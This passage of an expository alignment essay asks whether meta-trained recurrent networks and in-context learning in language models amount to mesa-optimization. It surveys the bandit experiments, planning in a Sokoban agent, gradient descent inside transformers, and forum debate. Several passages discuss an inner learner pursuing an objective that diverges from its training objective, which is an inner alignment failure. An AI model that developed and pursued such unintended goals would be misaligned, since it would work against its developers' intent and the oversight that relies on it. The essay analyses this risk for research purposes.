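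Ortega and colleagues illustrated the theory with a network of 20 LSTM units that predicted tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the correct probability of heads after $h$ heads and $t$ tails is $(h+1)/(h+t+2)$. The order of the tosses makes no difference, so an ideal predictor needs only the two counts, and its possible states form a grid. When they plotted the trained network's activity along its two main directions of variation, they saw a very similar grid.

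### Comparing the network with an ideal agent

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested the theory more thoroughly in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*. Mikulik also co-wrote the 2019 paper on mesa-optimization. The team trained LSTM networks on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits, all with known optimal solutions, and repeated the training ten times for each task. The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the optimal agents. Wang's 2016 network had done worse than Gittins indices on independent arms, but Mikulik's bandit networks were larger, with 256 units in each layer, and played much shorter games of 20 pulls.

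Mikulik and colleagues then tested whether the networks also resembled the optimal agents internally. They treated each agent as a machine that changes state as it receives inputs. One machine simulates another if every state of the second can be translated into a state of the first so that, given the same inputs, the two pass through corresponding states and give the same outputs. The researchers trained a small separate network to find the best translation in each direction, and measured how well the states and outputs matched on 500 new episodes.

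The optimal agents simulated the trained networks very well, but the networks did not always simulate the optimal agents accurately. The researchers attribute this to the networks retaining more information than they need. For example, the optimal agent is in the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, but the network may be in a different state after each, so no single network state corresponds to the optimal agent's state.

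Even untrained networks often matched the optimal agents' states well. A large recurrent network with random weights tends to reach a different state after each history, so another network can learn to read the counts from it. Being able to decode counts from a network's activity is therefore weak evidence that the network learned to keep them. The match between outputs is more informative, because it shows that the trained network responds to its states as an optimal agent would.

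This is good evidence about what the networks remember, but it doesn't show whether they search. The optimal bandit agents in the comparison did not look ahead during play, because they used Gittins indices that the researchers had calculated in advance. A network that did look ahead could have matched them equally well, since the method compares only states and outputs, not the steps between them. Extensive search is unlikely, though, because the networks process each pull in one pass through a few layers, which leaves little room to work through many possible futures.

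### A network that does plan

RL can produce planning in other recurrent networks. Wang and colleagues cited a 2007 study in which Roman Ilin and co-authors trained recurrent networks on random mazes. The networks learned to approximate dynamic programming, a standard way of calculating the best route by working backwards from the goal.

More direct evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Thomas Bush and colleagues examined a recurrent network designed by Arthur Guez and others at DeepMind. The network had learned to play through model-free RL, and nobody had programmed it to plan. Simple classifiers could predict from its activity which way the agent would later step onto each square and which way it would push each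 box. When the researchers changed the activity to represent a different route, the agent tended to follow the new one. It also solved more puzzles when it had extra time before its first move. Its planning resembled a search that works forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time.

Bush and his colleagues made a much stronger case for planning than Wang's group because they found the plans inside the network and changed them. But their result doesn't transfer to Wang's networks. In Sokoban the player can see the whole board, so the hard part is working out a sequence of moves, whereas a bandit player who knew the odds would have nothing left to plan. The Sokoban network also runs its recurrent layers several times before each move, which gives it more opportunity to compute.

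### Does the network have its own objective?

Wang's experiments offer even less evidence about goals. The researchers use the same reward as an input to the network, as the signal the outer algorithm uses to adjust the weights, and as the score in tests. A network whose goal was reward itself would pull the same arms as one whose goal was to find the better arm, or one that kept a counter and represented no objective. The results therefore don't show whether the network has a mesa-objective or, if it does, whether that objective differs from the base objective.

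The critic estimates a single value for the agent's current situation, with no separate estimate for each arm, and the network does not choose its actions by comparing such estimates. These are reasons to doubt that the critic's estimate is a represented objective, though it might look like one.

One commenter on Scholl's post pointed out that training selected the inner algorithm because it did the same task better, which is a reason to expect it to serve the base objective, at least on tasks like those in training. Demski suggested that an inner learner might diverge from that objective if rewards are rare, because it might develop its own internal reward to get faster feedback. An internal reward would help little in Wang's bandit tasks, because the network receives the result of every pull immediately.

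The tests on unfamiliar bandits come closest to showing a divergence, since networks trained on linked arms did worse on independent ones. But the counter suggests a more ordinary explanation. Suppose an agent that uses it faces two independent arms that pay with probabilities 0.9 and 0.7, and starts with the worse one. It wins most of the time, takes each win as evidence that the other arm is bad, and may stay with the worse arm indefinitely. The agent is still following a rule that earned high rewards in training, but the rule fails here because it assumes a link between the arms that no longer exists. An observer might wrongly conclude that the agent prefers the worse arm for its own sake.

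Researchers can also change an agent's apparent preferences through training. A Bayes-optimal agent maximizes average reward regardless of risk. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) describes changes to meta-training that produce agents sensitive to risk and to gaps in their own knowledge. Such an agent might turn down a gamble with a higher average reward, but its training produced that caution, so the refusal would not reveal a goal that conflicts with its training.

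Ortega and colleagues, including Wang, argue that meta-learning can arise without anyone intending it when a network with limited memory learns from one continuous stream of data. A network with finitely many internal states must eventually return to at least one of them repeatedly. Each stretch of data between two returns then works like a separate task with the same starting point, so training on the stream amounts to training on a series of tasks. They add that we cannot easily control what the network learns this way, and they describe the possible side effects as an open problem in AI safety. The argument is theoretical, and a large network might take far longer than any training run to return to exactly the same state. It makes unintended inner learning plausible, but it does not establish whether such a learner would search or what it would pursue.

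## Does a language model's adaptation to its prompt count as mesa-optimization?

Daniel Kokotajlo, another reader of Scholl's post, called it crazy that the networks keep learning with frozen weights. Gwern replied that the same thing happens elsewhere, giving as examples OpenAI's robot hand Dactyl and its language model GPT-3. OpenAI trained Dactyl's recurrent network in simulation on many slightly different hands, so the network has to adapt to how each new hand responds. GPT-3 was trained only to predict the next word of internet text, but if a user shows it a few English sentences with French translations, followed by another English sentence, it will usually continue in French. Researchers call this in-context learning, meaning that the model improves at a task because of material in its input while its weights stay the same.

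Abram Demski thought people reacted inconsistently to these cases. They were treating the RL experiments as mesa-optimization, but he had seen only speculation about mesa-optimization in GPT-3. He suspected this was because text prediction sounds harmless, whereas RL brings to mind an agent pursuing goals. He saw no reason why the inner learner should be more like an agent in one case than in the other.

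### Memory without recurrence

Wang and her co-authors listed a recurrent network among their conditions, but GPT-3 is a transformer, which isn't recurrent. Each time it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), it uses a mechanism called attention to draw on the relevant tokens in the preceding text, up to some maximum length.

Gwern didn't think this mattered in principle. The state of a recurrent network is a function of its history, usually one that loses information, so a large enough transformer given the whole history can compute the same thing. The transformer does layer by layer what the recurrent network does step by step over time. If GPT-3's input were limited to one token, it would be as unable to learn from context as a recurrent network with no memory.

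One commenter offered a game as a counterexample. A player picks a secret number at random, announces a scrambled version of it, and later has to reveal the original. The scrambling is easy to do but practically impossible to reverse. A recurrent network can keep the secret in its state, but a transformer that sees only the announcements would have to undo the scrambling. The commenter soon decided this was not a serious problem, because the transformer can recompute the secret if its input includes the random bits that produced it. Another commenter noted that GPT-3 does not control its history the way a recurrent network controls its memory. That difference has shrunk, since current language models often write long passages of reasoning into their context before they answer.

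Even if both architectures can hold the same inner algorithm, training may produce it more easily in one than in the other. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), by Stephanie Chan and colleagues, including Jane X. Wang, bears on this. They trained networks to label an image that followed a series of labelled images. Transformers learned to use the labels in the series when the training data, like language, had many rare items and items that appeared in bursts. Recurrent networks of similar size trained on the same data did not. But the labels stayed the same during training, so a network could memorize them in its weights instead, an option that Wang's networks trained on bandit tasks did not have.

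### Why training might produce a second learner

Gwern explains inner learning by arguing that a narrow algorithm can be more efficient than a general one. The outer algorithm has to work for almost any task, while the inner one only has to work for the tasks in training. Gwern estimates that Dactyl's network adapts to a new hand several orders of magnitude faster than the outer algorithm could retrain it. But the network would be useless for the video game Dota 2, which the same outer algorithm can also learn.

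Gwern's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* uses the same idea to compare trained networks with companies and living things. In each case, a slow process with a reliable measure of success, such as bankruptcy or death, shapes a faster process that may optimize for something slightly different. One example is a recurrent network in a T-shaped maze where the reward occasionally moves from one arm to the other. After training, the network might simply count its recent failures and switch arms after enough of them. Gwern calls this amortized optimization, meaning that training spreads a difficult calculation over many episodes and leaves behind a rule that takes little compute.

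The essay's reading list includes both of Wang's papers, and the maze illustrates their findings well. It gives less support to citing the papers as evidence of internal search, because a network has less need to search when it has a rule that takes little computation.

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern applies this thinking to GPT-3. The essay cites Wang's 2018 paper in a footnote and quotes Botvinick's remark that "you can't stop it". Gwern argues that a network can memorize many individual sums more easily than it can learn to add, but text from the internet contains far too many sums to memorize, so eventually the simplest way to predict them is to learn addition. Similarly, when the training text contains many slightly different tasks, a general method for picking up a task from its context may be simpler than a separate method for each. Gwern suggests that GPT-2, which had less than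 a hundredth as many weights as GPT-3, was too small or had too little training to learn such a general method.

Gwern's argument resembles the 2019 argument that diverse environments favour mesa-optimizers, but its conclusion is about learning and doesn't require search. OpenAI trained GPT-3 only to predict text, so GPT-3 is better evidence than Wang's experiments that inner learning can arise without anyone arranging for it. Gwern's explanation of why inner learning arose in GPT-3 is still a hypothesis, and the essay does not identify the algorithm GPT-3 learned.

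Meta-learning has a smaller part in Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. The essay's main claim is that AI systems that act for themselves will outperform systems that only answer questions, partly because they can choose which data to learn from and how long to compute. It cites a 2016 paper by Wang and colleagues and one by Duan and colleagues, probably the two meta-RL papers, in a long list of research on using networks to design networks, but its argument doesn't depend on either.

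### Learning a task or locating it

Demski used the weather to ask when a good forecast becomes a learning algorithm. If rain always lasts exactly two days, a network that predicts a second rainy day after the first has learned a fact about the weather, and nobody would call that inner learning. If rain only makes rain more likely the next day, one rainy day improves the forecast for another, which begins to look like learning from a single example. And if the chance of rain keeps rising as a wet spell goes on, the network will seem to get better at predicting rain with every rainy day, even though its weights are frozen.

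Finally, suppose the patterns change. Sometimes sun and rain alternate, sometimes a wet spell becomes more likely to end the longer it lasts, and sometimes the weather repeats a cycle such as rain, rain, sun. A network that predicts all this well has to adapt so flexibly that it resembles a general learning algorithm. Yet at each stage it has only learned a better model of how the future depends on the past, and no new agent obviously appears inside it. Demski thought that a sufficiently varied world might make general adaptation easier to learn than all the specific patterns, and that a network that learned to adapt this way might then count as a mesa-optimizer.

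Demski wanted to reserve the term "mesa-learner" for networks with a general learning algorithm, as opposed to a very good conditional model, which predicts what comes next given what came before. The blogger nostalgebraist had argued that GPT-3 was a conditional model. When GPT-3 sees a few sums in its prompt, it probably recognizes that the task is arithmetic, which it learned during training, rather than learning arithmetic from the sums. Demski called this "task location".

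A small calculation shows how similar the two can look. Suppose each town has a fixed probability $p$ that tomorrow's weather will match today's. One forecaster has trained only on towns where $p$ is 0.9 or 0.1, in equal numbers. If the weather in a new town has stayed the same $s$ times and changed $c$ times, the odds that this is a 0.9 town are $9^{s-c}$ to 1. Another forecaster has trained on towns where $p$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. It faces the same problem as the coin-toss predictor of Ortega and colleagues, so its best estimate of the probability that the weather will stay the same is $(s+1)/(s+c+2)$.

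After six days without a change and four with one, the first forecaster puts the chance of another day without a change at 0.89, and the second puts it at 0.58. The first has only picked one of the two kinds of town it trained on. If $p$ is really 0.5, it will keep giving confident forecasts in one direction or the other, while the second forecaster will settle near 0.5. Both use Bayes' rule correctly and improve with frozen weights, and they differ only in the range of towns they trained on.

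By this standard, the counter that solves Wang's medium bandit merely locates tasks, because there are only two possibilities. The bandits with independent arms are closer to the second forecaster's problem. Demski said he had no idea whether the RL networks were true mesa-learners.

Rohin Shah doubted that there was a sharp line between locating a task and learning one. He suggested that human reasoning might also count as a very good conditional model, and said the distinction was more like that between warm and hot water than between water and ice. Demski agreed that the boundary was fuzzy but still thought it mattered, because a system that only locates tasks should behave much as it did in training, while one that learns on the fly has more freedom to become good at something nobody intended. He therefore stayed worried even after downgrading Scholl's evidence from "significant" to "a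 small amount". He had previously thought of inner alignment failure as a black swan, an unlikely event that would come without warning, but now saw no reason why larger systems wouldn't keep moving from locating tasks towards learning them.

Later experiments support the idea of a spectrum. In *Pretraining Task Diversity and the Emergence of Non-Bayesian In-Context Learning for Regression* (2023), Allan Raventós and colleagues trained transformers to predict numbers from examples and varied the number of different training tasks. With few tasks, the transformers behaved like the first forecaster and failed on new ones. With more than a certain number of tasks, they could solve tasks unlike any in training.

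Real language models seem to use prompts partly to recognize a task and partly to learn something new. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Sewon Min and colleagues replaced the correct answers in prompts with random ones, and performance on classification tasks barely fell. The models seem to have used the examples mainly to recognize the kind of task. But in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023), Jerry Wei and colleagues found that when examples consistently reversed the meaning of labels, large models tended to follow the reversal and small ones did not. Following the reversal requires a model to learn something from the prompt that contradicts its training.

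Wang and Botvinick returned to bandits in *Meta-in-context learning in large language models* (2023), written with Julian Coda-Forno, the first author, and others. The researchers gave GPT-3 several two-armed bandits or number-prediction tasks in a row within one prompt. GPT-3's expectations about later tasks and its way of learning them both changed to fit the earlier ones. Training therefore does not completely fix even which tasks a model treats as likely.

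### Gradient descent inside a transformer

None of this identifies the inner algorithm. Johannes von Oswald and colleagues proposed one for a simple case in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022). Each prompt contains pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, where $y_i$ is a linear function of $x_i$, and the transformer has to predict $y$ for a new $x$. The function differs from prompt to prompt.

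An ordinary way to solve this is to start with a weight vector $w=0$ and adjust it to reduce the squared error $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i (w\cdot x_i-y_i)^2$. One step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ gives $w=\eta\sum_i y_i x_i$, so the prediction for the new $x$ is

$$w\cdot x=\eta\sum_i y_i\,(x_i\cdot x).$$

The right-hand side is a sum of the answers in the prompt, each weighted by how well its $x_i$ matches the new $x$. Linear attention, a simplified form of attention, can calculate this sum exactly. One layer of it can therefore make the same prediction as a model after one step of gradient descent, without changing the transformer's own weights.

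Von Oswald and colleagues then trained such transformers on the task. The trained networks either learned weights equivalent to those the researchers had worked out by hand or made very similar predictions. Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent by learning to correct for the shape of the error surface. The researchers concluded that trained transformers become mesa-optimizers.

Their inner algorithm fits the 2019 definition better than Wang's does, because it adjusts a set of weights, $w$, although these exist only implicitly in the network's activity. With one layer, "search" is still a loose description, because the network computes a weighted sum and never evaluates the error of any candidate $w$. The description fits better with several layers. In the researchers' construction, each layer passes on the error that remains for every example, and the next layer reduces it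 further.

In *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?* (2022), Ekin Akyürek and colleagues found that the standard method that best matched a transformer's predictions changed with the network's depth and the noise in the data. Deqing Fu and colleagues (2023) found that a faster method related to Newton's method matched their transformers better than gradient descent did.

A more basic criticism is that these transformers were trained only on regression problems. Lingfeng Shen, Aayush Mishra and Daniel Khashabi asked in 2023 whether the result carries over to models trained on natural text. They pointed out that the order of the examples affects in-context learning but not a gradient step on all of them together. They also found that prompting and gradient descent changed the outputs of LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta, in different ways. The regression experiments show that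 a transformer can learn to run an optimization algorithm, but they are weak evidence that language models use the same one.

### Learned optimization as the default

Some alignment writers apply the label much more widely. *Why almost every RL agent does learned optimization* (2023), from the AI safety company Conjecture, cites both of Wang's papers and uses Duan's term RL² for any RL agent that learns to run another RL algorithm in its activations. It treats RL² as a form of learned optimization, and in-context learning as the current name for the same phenomenon in language models.

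The post lists four conditions for RL²: observations related to reward, observations related to past actions, a memory, and a range of tasks. It argues that ordinary RL usually meets all of them. An agent in a game can often see whether it is doing well, so it doesn't need the reward as a separate input, which Wang's group supplied in their bandit experiments. Even a single maze becomes a range of tasks if the agent starts from random positions or sometimes acts at random. An agent without internal memory may be able to store information in its surroundings. The post concludes that RL² is "pretty much inevitable in most interesting settings".

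That conclusion is plausible only because the category is broad. If a random starting position is enough to create a range of tasks, almost any agent that responds to its situation will qualify. Conjecture concedes that this blurs the boundary between RL² and mere adaptation, and that RL² is not dangerous in itself. The danger would come from planning, for which Conjecture cites tentative evidence: planning-like behaviour in the networks that Guez and colleagues trained, the theory of the prefrontal cortex, and the mathematics of Ortega and colleagues.

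The last is the one the post finds most convincing. If $\psi$ stands for the unknown facts about the current task and $h$ for the history so far, training pushes the agent to choose action $a$ with probability

$$P(a\mid h)=\int P(a\mid\psi,h)\,P(\psi\mid h)\,d\psi.$$

An agent could approximate this by imagining a few likely versions of the task, working out the best action in each, and weighing the results, which would look like planning. But according to the post, an agent might instead learn heuristics that approximate the whole integral at once, and in the medium bandit a counter does this exactly. The sketch also leaves out exploration. In Wang's bandit with eleven arms, the network pulled the eleventh arm for its clue. An agent that reasoned as sketched would never do this, because the eleventh arm is never the best one to pull if the agent already knows the task.

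A reader of the post had a different doubt, that agents would probably never plan well enough to be dangerous unless their programmers had written some planning into them, though evolution had produced humans without a hand-written planner. The post's author tentatively disagreed, because learned methods have often overtaken hand-written ones in AI.

### Errors in a prompt and goals in the world

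Evan Hubinger was more willing than most to include language models. He told Demski that language modelling "ticks all of the boxes necessary to produce mesa-optimizers". When a reader asked what learning could take place within a single step, he gave text prediction as his example, saying that a model has to learn from the prompt what the human is trying to do. The reader accepted that this was learning in the everyday sense, but replied that it needn't involve an inner RL algorithm.

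The same distinction applies to gradient descent inside a transformer. Its objective is the error on examples already in the prompt. It adjusts only the predictions, and it stops when the transformer gives its answer. A transformer that fits a line to ten points would gain nothing from making the next ten points easier to fit. Even if it ran a perfect optimization algorithm, it would have no preferences about what happens, unlike a planning network of the kind that Hubinger and colleagues described.

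A language model could still behave as if it had goals, because people with goals wrote much of the text it learned to predict. Gwern writes in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that the danger of planning inside question-answering systems seemed mostly theoretical until GPT-3 proved so good at imitating agents. Any such goal would come from the character the model imitates. The inner learning algorithm would help the model infer that character from the prompt, and the algorithm's own objective could still be accurate prediction.

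Language model training has also become more like Wang's experiments since 2020. Developers now commonly follow text prediction with reinforcement learning, often on tasks where the model acts, sees the result and tries again. Gwern's *'meta-learning' directory*, which groups meta-RL with in-context learning, includes *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025), by Jiang and colleagues. They train a language model over several attempts at the same task, so that it can gain from exploring early and using what it finds later, much as Duan's agents did in their mazes. What the model learns within its context then helps it earn reward as well as predict text, so the argument that its inner objective is only a prediction error no longer applies to it.
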